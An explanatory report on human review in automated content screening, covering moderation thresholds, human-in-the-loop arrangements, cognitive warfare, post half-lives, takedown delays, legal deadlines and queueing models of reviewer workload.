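# Human review in automated content screening when time is short

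## How automated screening works and where people can take part

Automated screening means using software to examine content, estimate whether it is harmful or part of a hostile campaign, and then either act on it or raise an alert. Social media companies screen posts, advertisements and accounts this way, and governments and military bodies are interested in similar tools for finding foreign influence campaigns. Screening is automated mainly because of volume. Users of Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, more than any workforce could read. According to *How technology detects violations*, a 2023 page by Meta, which owns both services, software finds over 90 percent of the content the company acts on before any user reports it, in most categories of violation. That percentage does not account for harmful posts that nobody found.

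Software makes mistakes, and a person who checks its decisions can catch some of them. A review step is a point at which a person examines an item, a decision or an alert. Review steps cost money and take time, and a post keeps reaching people while it waits for a reviewer.

During 2026 the largest platforms cut back on human review. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes a narrower goal than Hutchinson's headline suggests, which is to give AI more than 90 percent of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. TikTok is also cutting moderators (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). The Electronic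 Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary. By July 2026 it saw automated moderation as permanent, as the title of York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) shows.

### One post, from upload to appeal

In an example from Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one user posts an image with a misleading headline about public health, and another posts a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar visible along the top. This section follows the screenshot through the screening process, assuming Meta has already judged that the original breaks its rules.

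The first step is detection. Software can compare the screenshot with images that Meta has already found to break the rules, or run models that look for signals such as nudity in a photo or the meaning of a text. A user can also report the post, but a person may not read the report, because Meta lets software settle the reports it can analyse.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the post is to break a given rule. Say it gives the screenshot a score of 0.88 out of 1. A separate program uses the score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people), send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. The company can therefore change what happens to a post without changing the model. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali,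 *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). With a deletion threshold of 0.80, the screenshot would be deleted, but if the company raised the threshold to 0.95, the screenshot would stay up or go to a reviewer.

Users can appeal after the software has carried out the decision. People are supposed to decide the most serious appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), updated in March, lists the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts among the tasks that people keep. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban was often more AI. Both descriptions can be accurate if a person decides the final stage of an appeal but few users reach that stage.

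In Meta's example, a third image is almost identical to the others, but someone has changed two words so that the headline is now accurate. If the software deletes this image, it has made a false positive, which is action against acceptable content. A false negative is a failure to act on harmful content, such as when the software treats the harmful screenshot as new and leaves it up. For any given model, raising the threshold for deletion reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

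A better model can catch more violations and make fewer mistakes, and Meta says its newer systems do. It reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60 percent. In November 2026, the company gave more modest averages of 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10 percent more violations found. It was responding to employees who had complained to the Guardian. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams" and systems that take down acceptable posts and handle nuance badly, particularly outside English. Meta's figures do not refute the employees, because an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. The figures also do not show how many errors remain.

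Latency and throughput are two measures of screening speed. Latency is the time between an item's appearance and the response to it. If a screenshot goes up at 9:00 and comes down at 9:47, the latency is 47 minutes. Detection might take 2 of those minutes, waiting in a queue 40, review 4 and execution 1. Throughput is the number of items that a system or team completes per unit of time, such as 30 posts per reviewer per hour. A team can have high throughput but long latency if it clears 10,000 posts a day from a two-day backlog.

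### What the system does while the person is silent

A person can take part before the system acts, during the action with the power to stop it, or afterward. People may also only write the rules and never see individual posts. The usual names for these arrangements, such as "human in the loop", are not much help in doubtful cases, where it is easier to ask what the system may do while the person has not responded.

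| Position of the person | If the person stays silent | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The system waits | Human in the loop | A post stays up until a reviewer approves its removal |
| During the action | The system acts, and the person can still stop it | Human on the loop | An operator watches removals on a dashboard and can halt them |
| After the action | The system has already acted | Human out of the loop for that post | A reviewer reads the appeal the next day |
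| Setting the rules | The system acts within limits that people chose | Human out of the loop for that post | A policy team picks the score at which software deletes |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal role. The process cannot produce a decision without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs by default. The paper also counts later reviewers and rule-setters as on the loop, provided they can go on correcting the process. One of its examples is a car that brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, although someone can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes in advance. Meta's account of its own review process gives this broad definition some support. *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that reviewers mark which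 policy a post violates and that these labels train the software, so a ruling on one post affects how later ones are handled. Still, nobody could have stopped that particular braking, and a user whose post has been removed cares about that particular post. The stricter usage reflects this by counting such reviewers and rule-setters as out of the loop.

A harder case to classify is software that marks an account for suspension, notifies a reviewer, and suspends the account after ten minutes unless the reviewer objects. The reviewer is on the loop, because the suspension goes ahead even if they are at lunch. It looks like a human in the loop because the reviewer is notified before the account is suspended.

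In the well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that moving from one level to the other changes the kind of role the human has, and the ten-minute case supports this. If the rule were reversed, so that the suspension lapsed unless the reviewer approved it within ten minutes, the same reviewer would then be in the loop.

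The veto rule and the approval rule lead to different errors when reviewers fall behind. Suppose sixty notices arrive together, and the only reviewer on duty needs a minute for each and has time to check only ten. Under the veto rule, the system deactivates the other fifty accounts without review, and any mistakes among them are false positives. The reviewer is nominally on the loop but has no time to veto those fifty decisions. Under the approval rule, the fifty accounts stay active, and any mistakes are false negatives.

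One system can combine several arrangements, so the silence test applies to each action separately. For example, a system might demote a suspicious post immediately but delete it only after a person approves. The test identifies only a person's position in the process. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without judging any of them is still in the loop, as Baum and Laux point out, but provides no oversight.

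### Cognitive warfare

Platforms mostly look for posts and accounts that break a rule, while military bodies worry about the campaigns a post may belong to. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command that develops the alliance's future ways of fighting, describes cognitive warfare as a fight for "cognitive superiority" through "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities", in peacetime as well as in war. This means hostile activity meant to change or degrade how people or institutions think and decide. An earlier version of the concept, which Deppe and Schaal analysed in *Cognitive warfare* (2024), defined it as a set of activities that affect attitudes and behaviour. The version NATO has since approved treats it as the contest for cognitive superiority itself.

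Russia's response to the poisoning of Sergei Skripal shows what NATO's planners have in mind. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. Russia put out dozens of explanations, including that the nerve agent came from the British laboratory at Porton Down, that the British had staged the attack, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), by Peter Clarke and Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept, argues that Russia only needed people to think the truth was probably unknowable, not to believe a particular story.

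A single false post is at most one piece of a cognitive warfare effort, and its author is often just mistaken. Disinformation is falsehood spread in order to deceive, and cognitive warfare doesn't require it. Krewson and Clarke think adversaries are most effective when their material is true and inflames a real grievance. Cognitive warfare can also use means other than messages. An army may destroy a bridge chiefly to influence how the population sees its government. Information operations are also narrower than cognitive warfare. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the alliance's Chief Scientist that does not represent NATO's official position, describes them as a military function. Staff advise on and coordinate information activities to affect the will, understanding and capability of adversaries and other approved parties. According to the same report, cognitive warfare is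 not solely military, need not aim at a specific audience, and may be carried out by someone who doesn't know how it will change behaviour.

This is a problem for a system that scores posts one at a time, because any one of the Salisbury stories might have come from someone who sincerely believed it. To recognise a campaign, a screener needs evidence about who is posting and whether they are acting together.

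Many critics think "cognitive warfare" is a new label for old practice. Nilsson, Haga and Hellström (2026), in *Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare*, reviewed 52 publications, of which 44 were primarily conceptual and only three primarily empirical. Nineteen did not try to distinguish cognitive warfare from related concepts. The reviewers note that a writer in the 1940s already described psychological warfare as the application of psychology to war. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer, makes a similar complaint in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* and adds that relabelling hides the reasons earlier influence programmes failed. Congress has required the Pentagon to define the term and explain how it relates to existing activities. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, agrees that cognitive warfare is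 not new and calls the word "warfare" somewhat misleading, but she argues that the speed and reach of the technology have changed. NATO has added to the confusion. Krewson insists that the concept is about more than disinformation, yet the alliance announced it in 2024 under the title *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation*.

For screening, the name "cognitive warfare" matters less than the measures its war language may be used to justify. Henning Lahmann, in Verfassungsblog's *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), objects that this language makes an influence campaign sound as directly damaging as a missile, when research in the cognitive and social sciences keeps finding limited effects. Krewson and Clarke, on the other side of the argument, also admit that the evidence for influence operations is thin. Lahmann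 fears that an exaggerated threat will bring exaggerated countermeasures, such as government software that monitors traffic across many platforms and sends warnings to citizens' phones. A platform can cite its contract with the user when it removes a post, but a state has no such contract, and its citizens have a right to free expression against it. Devidal's *Cognitive warfare* (2026) also raises humanitarian concerns about treating the human brain as a battlefield.

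Lahmann's best example is the 2023 bedbug panic in Paris. The rumour presumably began without Russian help, and Russian operatives exploited it once it was spreading. Lahmann asks at what point it became cognitive warfare. Answering that takes judgement and evidence from outside the post, which takes time to gather. Deleting the thousandth copy of a known scam takes very little judgement or outside evidence. This difference raises the question of which decisions need a person and when that person must act.

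## How much time there is before a response loses its value

Deleting a post or showing it to fewer people affects only those who have not seen it yet. The time a reviewer can spend on a decision therefore depends on how fast the post reaches its audience, which usually takes an hour or two on X and can take weeks on YouTube.

### A time budget for one post

The half-life of a post is the time in which it receives half of all the views it will ever get. In the simplest model, the rate of new views keeps halving over each half-life. If the half-life is h, then half of the views are still to come after a time h, a quarter after 2h and an eighth after 3h. After any delay d, the share still to come is

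2^(−d/h)

and no response at that point can prevent more than this. For a post with a half-life of 2 hours, a response after 1 hour can prevent about 71 percent of the views, a response after 4 hours 25 percent, and a response after 12 hours about 2 percent.

Rearranging the formula shows that a response has to come within h × log₂(1/s) to prevent a share s of the views. With a half-life h of 2 hours, it has to come within 2 hours to prevent half of the views and within 18 minutes to prevent 90 percent.

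The delay in the formula is the post's whole latency. In the earlier example, most of the loss came from waiting in the queue. The screenshot came down after 47 minutes, including 40 in the queue and 4 with a reviewer. With a half-life of 2 hours, that removal prevents 76 percent of the views. It would have prevented 96 percent without the queue, but only 78 percent if the queue had stayed and the review had been instant.

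Fixing a moderation mistake loses value just as quickly. If software wrongly deletes a post and an appeal restores it 12 hours later, the post has missed about 98 percent of its audience, unless the platform shows it in people's feeds as if it were new. Corrections, such as the Community Notes under posts on X, also reach fewer people the later they appear.

### Measured half-lives

Twitter (now X) began showing public view counts in December 2022. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) used these counts to track about 5,000 tweets for 11 hours, then checked them again at 24 hours. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to get half of its first day's views. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because some tweets took much longer than most.

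*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) studied public Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to Northeastern University's own summary, *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), the data covered 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023. The median post took three hours to gather half of its likes, shares and comments. The researchers checked the English-language pages only every six hours, which is too infrequent to measure a three-hour median precisely. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) took readings every five minutes on the Chinese platform Weibo and found that most views of 94,009 posts came within four hours.

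People often compare platforms using a yearly compilation by the consultant Scott Graffius. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) gives a half-life of 52 minutes for X, 86 minutes for Facebook, about 18 hours for Instagram and 10.6 days for YouTube. These figures are rough at best. Graffius pools many public and proprietary datasets without showing how, and gives TikTok a half-life of zero minutes, which cannot literally be true. The 2023 edition gave Twitter 24 minutes, less than a third of what Pfeffer and colleagues measured that January, though part of the gap may come from Graffius counting engagement instead of views.

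The table applies the halving formula to some of these estimates.

| Platform and measure | Half-life | Still to come after 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, engagement (Graffius) | 52 minutes | 45% | 4% | about 0% |
| Twitter, views (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 79.5 minutes | 59% | 12% | about 0% |
| Facebook news pages, engagement (Edelson and colleagues) | 3 hours | 79% | 40% | 0.4% |
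| Instagram, engagement (Graffius) | 18 hours | 96% | 86% | 40% |
| YouTube, engagement (Graffius) | 10.6 days | over 99% | 99% | 94% |

The last column is too pessimistic for the fast platforms, because real posts have longer tails than the formula implies. In the Facebook data, 16.5 percent of engagement arrived after the first 48 hours. If engagement had halved every three hours, less than 0.002 percent would have arrived that late. One reason is that a mixture of fast and slow posts has a long tail even if each post follows the curve exactly. Individual posts also depart from the curve. Pfeffer and colleagues found that some tweets almost completely stopped getting views after a quick burst, while others kept getting them at a rate roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the tweet's age. At that rate, new views halve only each time the tweet's age doubles.

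Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled posts as a kind of contagion, in which each post provokes further posts, and fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. For tweets tagged #climatescam, the median half-life (the time in which a post provokes half of its direct responses) was 7.5 minutes. In the model, removal after 24 hours still prevents 29 percent of the harmful posts, because responses tail off more slowly than they would if they kept halving every 7.5 minutes. With steady halving, removal after 24 hours would come 192 half-lives after the post and achieve almost nothing.

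Removing a harmful post a day after it appears still prevents some responses, because about 14 percent of direct responses come later than that, and those would have provoked responses of their own. A typical #climatescam post provokes 0.75 further posts on average, so a chain contains 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, counting the first. Removing every harmful post in the chain 24 hours after it appears lowers 0.75 to about 0.65 and shortens the chain to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29 percent. For tweets under "America First" hashtags, which provoked only 0.44 further posts each, the same policy prevents 13 percent of posts. Late removal therefore does more good against content that spreads strongly, even when it spreads fast. The estimate is generous because it assumes that moderators find every harmful post in the chain, and it describes Twitter as it was in 2022.

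An average half-life may also be a poor guide to the posts that matter most. The median tweet in Pfeffer and colleagues' first sample had seven views after half an hour, too few to make reviewing a false claim urgent. On Facebook, the top 1 percent of English-language posts drew 58 percent of all engagement. Some content also regains attention later. *Scalable AI-Driven Analytics for User Engagement and Stance Detection on Social Media* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the comments on conspiracy videos came in the first seven days, but that outside events later set off new bursts. The time budget then starts again, so a video that a reviewer may have been right to skip as too obscure could need review months later.

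Edelson and colleagues also estimated what real removals achieved. They trained a model to predict how much engagement each removed post would have received, and compared this with what it had received before Facebook took it down. Removal prevented only 24 to 30 percent of the predicted engagement. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result does not show how fast Facebook handles threats or propaganda. Laura Edelson attributes the problem to a mismatch between a fast feed and slow moderation. A platform could therefore close the gap by speeding up moderation or by slowing the feed, reducing a post's distribution while someone reviews it.

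### The takedown audit

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long five platforms took to act on illegal content in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. The researchers took the 2024 entries in which the five platforms gave illegality as the reason, and counted the days between each item's posting and the platform's action.

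| Platform | Entries | Estimated mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues estimated the mean delay, τ, by fitting the curve e^(−t/τ) to the share of items still online after t days. The median delay under this curve is shorter, about 0.69τ, which is 4 days for TikTok and 198 for YouTube. The curve fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates the number of very long ones, so the researchers call their estimates optimistic.

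YouTube's figure of 286 days mostly reflects copyright enforcement and is a poor guide to how YouTube responds to incitement. Copyright violations make up 92 percent of YouTube's entries, with an estimated delay of 276 days. The estimate is 12 days for hate speech and 2,362 days for privacy violations. TikTok's estimates range from 1 day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud. The entries are a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample, because platforms classify more than 99 percent of the content they act on as a breach of their own terms, whether or not it is illegal. The entries also leave out content that nobody removed.

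The researchers simulated a social network to estimate how the delays affect exposure. It has 10,006 accounts joined by about 1.8 million follower links, taken from Twitter data. At each step, an account may post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing, and it is more likely to reshare items that are appealing, recent and popular. One post in a hundred is illegal. Every illegal post has the same chance of removal at each step, set to produce a chosen mean delay, and removal deletes the post from every feed. The researchers tried mean delays from 2 hours to 739 days, ran the simulation 70 times for each, and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

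When the mean delay was below about nine hours, removal cut illegal content's share of feeds, its views, and its reach (the number of people who saw any of it) by 95 to 100 percent. At one day, removal cut views and reach by only about 60 percent. Beyond 46 days, it no longer noticeably changed the share of illegal content in feeds. Mean delays on TikTok and Facebook fall between nine hours and 46 days, and those on the other three platforms are longer.

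A mean delay of nine hours seems long compared with the halving curve, on which removing a post with a two-hour half-life after nine hours prevents only 4 percent of its views. Part of the difference is that a mean of nine hours includes many posts that are removed much sooner, but the length of the simulation's steps probably matters more. The researchers set account activity from daily averages and expressed delays in days, which suggests that each step represents one day. If so, the removal rule deletes 93 percent of illegal posts at each step when the mean delay is nine hours and 63 percent when it is one day, and both figures are close to the reductions the simulation produced. A simulation with one-day steps can show that weeks are too long, but it can't show what happens within the first few hours, so nine hours is not a safe target for a post on X.

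Truong and colleagues also note that much of the delay seems to come before detection. In their 2024 transparency reports, most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. Reports for Germany and Austria from 2022 show that platforms removed 80 percent of illegal content within 24 hours. If the total delay is several weeks and the part after a notice is about a day, the content must have spent most of its time online before anyone flagged it. The evidence is indirect because the database does not record when a platform detected an item, and the transparency reports cover a different mix of content.

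Suppose an illegal post stays on Facebook for 31 days, and Facebook spends the last day reviewing it. Removing the review would cut the delay to 30 days, which would hardly change how many people see the post. Finding the post three weeks earlier would help more, but reviewers cannot act on a post before it is found. If software flags a post two minutes after upload, however, review may account for nearly all of the delay.

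### When the situation changes during the decision

Besides a shrinking audience, military writers worry that the situation itself changes while an institution is making up its mind. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, make this argument in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*. They start from the OODA loop, air force colonel John Boyd's account of fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

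1. An institution decides on the strength of what it observed at the start of the cycle.
2. Beliefs, relationships and hostile messages go on changing during the cycle, whatever speed the institution works at, and AI makes them change faster.
3. By the time the institution acts, its picture of the situation may be out of date.
4. Taking longer in order to keep the picture accurate does not solve this, because the chance to act may pass in the meantime.
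5. Advantage therefore depends on staying in step with the situation, as well as on deciding quickly and well.

The argument depends most on the claim that beliefs change within a single decision cycle, but that claim has the least evidence. Murray and colleagues take it from Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Without a Map* (2026), in which the US Army officers John Wilcox and Ryan Walters compare public opinion to a flock of starlings that keeps changing shape with no leader. Wilcox and Walters give the hypothetical example of a deepfake video that spreads just as a unit prepares to deploy. While staff officers coordinate and lawyers review the options, the story changes and reaches new audiences, so the approved response answers a claim that people have stopped making. This is plausible, but the half-lives above confirm only that attention moves within hours, not that beliefs change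 as fast.

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy in which machines would observe the situation, interpret it and carry out orders at their own speed. People would supervise by setting the aims, the limits and the criteria for engagement. A person would still make the decision itself, because handing it to a machine would give up accountability for the use of force, which Murray and colleagues consider unacceptable. In the terms of the previous section, the person is on the loop for most of the cycle and in the loop at the point of decision.

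The decision remains a bottleneck under this design, but the design can still save a lot of time. Suppose a team takes 5 hours to observe, 6 to interpret, 4 to decide and 3 to act, or 18 hours in all. If machines reduce everything except the decision to a few minutes, the response comes after about 4 hours. For a post with a two-hour half-life, that raises the share of views the team can still prevent from 0.2 percent to almost 25 percent. Nearly all the remaining delay is the decision, which faster machines cannot shorten. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the same objection to AI tools that assist human analysts, arguing that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person handles the "decide" step.

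The design also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Murray and colleagues have the machines take more frequent readings while they observe, interpret and act, but do not mention more frequent readings during the decision. A commander who deliberates for four hours is still relying on information that is getting older. Updates would help, but a commander who has to reconsider after each one may never reach a decision.

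Wilcox and Walters argue that responses are delayed because the people who plan them lack the authority to approve them, so each response has to pass through one office after another. They want commanders to approve a limited set of responses in advance, each tied to a measurable sign such as how fast a story is spreading. This is much faster because the human decision is made before the situation arises, but nobody looks at the particular case before the system acts.

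Reasoning about the use of force applies only partly to screening posts. Nobody can undo a lethal strike, whereas a platform can restore a deleted post, even if most of the audience has gone by then. Platforms also make far more such decisions than commanders do, too many for a person to review each one. The Cipher Brief's piece suggests a better distinction, with different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and for narrow and broad consequences. By that standard, hiding one copy of a known fake for an hour hardly needs a person's approval. Publicly accusing a foreign government of running a campaign does, because it is hard to take back, and it happens rarely enough for people to decide every case. Government removals also differ from military decisions because the reason for human review is the citizen's right to free expression, which has little to do with the accountability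 of commanders.

### Posts, campaigns and elections

Some cognitive attacks leave plenty of time to respond. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare: Definition, Framework, and Case Study*, separate acute effects, which appear within minutes to days, from chronic effects, which build up over weeks to years. An acute attack might make a commander hesitate during an operation. A chronic one wears down trust in institutions until people no longer know whom to believe, and it influences what they notice and find credible when the next acute attack comes. The distinction is conceptual and the paper's case study is made up, so the paper does not establish how common either kind is. Still, the distinction is a fair reply to the demand for speed at every point, because spending a week finding out who is behind an attack loses little if the attack takes two years to work.

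The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a response to a single post loses its value much sooner than a response to the whole campaign. Suppose a campaign publishes at an even pace for 90 days, its posts have a half-life of two hours, and investigators need three days to prove that the accounts are working together. By then the first posts have reached nearly everyone they will ever reach, so removing them achieves almost nothing. But removing the whole network of accounts on day three prevents 97 percent of the campaign's posts, and removing it on day 30 still prevents two thirds. Waiting can also help, because deleting a few accounts on the first morning may warn the operators before investigators have found the rest.

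After the Salisbury poisoning, each of Russia's explanations could spread and fade within a day or so, and a correction a week later would have reached few of the people who saw it. But the confusion they were meant to cause depended on all of them together, over a much longer period. People therefore had time to study the explanations as a group, though not to intervene carefully in each one.

Elections impose a third kind of time limit, because voting ends at a fixed time. Suppose that a false claim that a polling station has closed appears three hours before voting ends, and that its views have a half-life of two hours. Only views before the close count, because later ones can't keep anyone from voting. Removing the claim after one hour prevents 55 percent of those views, removing it after two hours prevents 23 percent, and removing it after three hours prevents none. The ordinary formula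 would give 71, 50 and 35 percent. Removal the next day would be too late to help voters, but it may still protect trust in the result. If the same claim appeared three weeks before the election, a reviewer would have time to telephone the election office.

### Legal deadlines

Several laws now set time limits for removing content. The limits differ in length, in what triggers them, and in who has judged the content by then.

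| Law | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Who has already judged the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content online | 1 hour | The company receives a removal order | A national authority |
| India's IT Rules, as amended in 2026 | 3 hours | The company receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | A court or a government official |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | The platform receives a valid request from the person depicted or their representative | Only the person making the request |
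| EU Digital Services Act | "Expeditiously" | The platform becomes aware of illegal content, often through a user's notice | Often only the person who sent the notice |

The EU's one-hour rule has applied since June 2022. An authority that has never sent an order to a particular company must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand. The American act covers intimate images published without consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed time limit, though Schneider and Rizoiu mistakenly took its limit to be 24 hours. Truong and colleagues describe the act as a retreat from older national laws such as Germany's, which gave platforms 24 hours for obviously illegal content and seven days for the rest.

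The shortest limits apply where a public authority has already made the judgement. Someone at the company then has to check that the order is genuine and find the item, but does not have to judge whether a video is terrorist propaganda. The platform has more to do in the 48 hours allowed by the American act, because it has only the complainant's word that the image shows them and that they did not agree to its publication. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform may have to decide a question of law itself, and a vague deadline suits that better than a short one.

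India's rule is the most disputed of the four. The limit for official orders used to be 36 hours, according to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers, and the amendment also cut the time for resolving a user's complaint from 15 days to 7. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) reported that the new limits took effect on 20 February 2026. The government did not explain why it shortened the deadline. A critic quoted in The Nation's *India sets 3-hour deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content* (2026) called removal in three hours "practically impossible" for social media firms. The claim seems too strong for an order that names a single post, which a company can find and block within minutes, but it is more convincing if the company wants a lawyer to consider whether the order is valid. There are good reasons to want that lawyer, because the person who judged the content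 may be a government official and the content may be criticism of the government.

Indian courts are now hearing challenges to the wider blocking system. In September the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned petitions by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani against Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown demands, as reported in Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). On 19 November the Delhi High Court issued notice on a petition by the legal news service LiveLaw (2026), which wants Instagram to restore two videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Six days later an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing petitioned the same court to strike down a central part of the automated blocking mandate. Sinha's *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (2026) reports that the petition calls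 Meta's systems "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression".

Tight deadlines can also push companies to delete posts before considering them carefully, especially when missing a deadline means a fine. France tried a 24-hour limit in 2020, but its Constitutional Council struck down the law. Truong and colleagues explain that the limit left companies no time to wait for a judge, even though it is often unclear whether a post is unlawful.

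None of the four time limits starts when the post appears. If an official notices a post with a two-hour half-life after one hour and the platform removes it three hours later, the removal can still prevent a quarter of the post's views. If the official notices it after ten hours, removal three hours later prevents about 1 percent. Cutting the platform's limit from three hours to one would raise that to about 2 percent, but anyone who wanted to check the order would have two fewer hours to do so.

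## What a review step does to throughput

A queue like the one that held up the screenshot can form even when a team has enough people to finish the day's work, because posts arrive unevenly and a team that is nearly always busy has little time to catch up.

### How waiting time grows

Utilisation is the rate at which items arrive for review divided by the rate at which reviewers can finish them. A team that can finish 100 items an hour and receives 80 has a utilisation of 80 percent. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

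1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 100 an hour and 80 arrivals an hour, that is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. The table gives results for the same team at higher loads. Its last column uses a formula from course notes at KTH, a Swedish university.

| Arrivals per hour | Mean time in the system | Average number of items in the system | Share of items that wait over 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
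| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 | 2% |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 | 12% |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 | 35% |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 | 81% |

The third column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each item spends there. With 95 arrivals an hour and 12 minutes (0.2 hours) per item, the average is 95 × 0.2 = 19 items. The law holds for almost any stable queue, whatever the order of review, so a manager can use it to estimate delays from a count of the items in the system. If a team handles 100 items an hour and usually has 500 in the system, the average item takes five hours.

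Between the last two rows, the workload rises by about 4 percent and the delay rises fivefold. Lecture notes from TU Eindhoven attribute this to variation in when items arrive and how long they take. If a post arrived exactly every 36 seconds and every review took exactly 36 seconds, the team could be busy all the time without a queue. In practice, posts come in bunches, and a reviewer who had nothing to do at 9:00 can't use that time to review a post that arrives at 9:10. At 99 percent utilisation, the team has only 36 spare seconds an hour to clear a backlog.

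A little extra capacity helps a lot for the same reason. If the team with 99 arrivals an hour could finish 104 items in that time instead of 100, the mean time would fall from 60 minutes to 12.

The formula assumes that items arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary widely around their mean, that nobody withdraws an item, and that the whole team works like one very fast reviewer. The delay it gives is a long-run average. A queue that starts empty at 99 percent utilisation takes weeks to approach that average, so on most days the delay would be well above or below an hour.

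The same pattern appears at Facebook, where reviewers work under messier conditions. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that replays the company's past review jobs along with reviewers' schedules and skills. In one simulated test, moving a queue to a team in Texas raised the team's utilisation from 96.4 to 99.6 percent and the mean time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). This was a sevenfold increase, compared with the ninefold increase that the single-queue formula predicts. Facebook disguised sensitive numbers in the paper's charts, so the example is better evidence of the pattern than of the company's actual review times.

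Makhijani and colleagues built a simulator because they could not rely on the textbook formulas. Arrivals and staffing at Facebook change through the day, and at times more work arrives than reviewers can finish.

### Surges

Suppose the team that can review 100 items an hour normally receives 80 an hour, but then receives 120 an hour for three hours. The backlog grows by 20 items an hour and reaches 60. When arrivals fall back to 80 an hour, the team clears the backlog at 20 items an hour, which takes another three hours. An item that arrives at the peak waits 36 minutes. Over the six hours, the backlog averages 30 items and arrivals average 100 an hour, so by Little's law the surge adds 18 minutes to the average wait.

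If the team normally received 95 items an hour, it would clear the same 60-item backlog at only 5 an hour, which would take 12 hours. Spare capacity that looks wasteful on a quiet day therefore determines how long a backlog takes to clear.

An adversary could deliberately cause a surge by posting decoys or filing false reports. For the team that normally receives 95 items an hour, 6 extra an hour would make the backlog grow for as long as they kept coming. The platform can respond by sending fewer items to reviewers when the queue is long, as *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes.

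### Many reviewers and several approvals

A real team of ten might have the same capacity of 100 items an hour, with each person taking 6 minutes per item. The average time per item is then at least about 6 minutes, even on a quiet day. The standard formula for several reviewers sharing one queue gives a mean time, including waiting, of about 7 minutes at 80 arrivals an hour, 16 at 95 and 64 at 99. Dividing the same capacity among ten people makes little difference near full utilisation, because nearly all of the delay is waiting.

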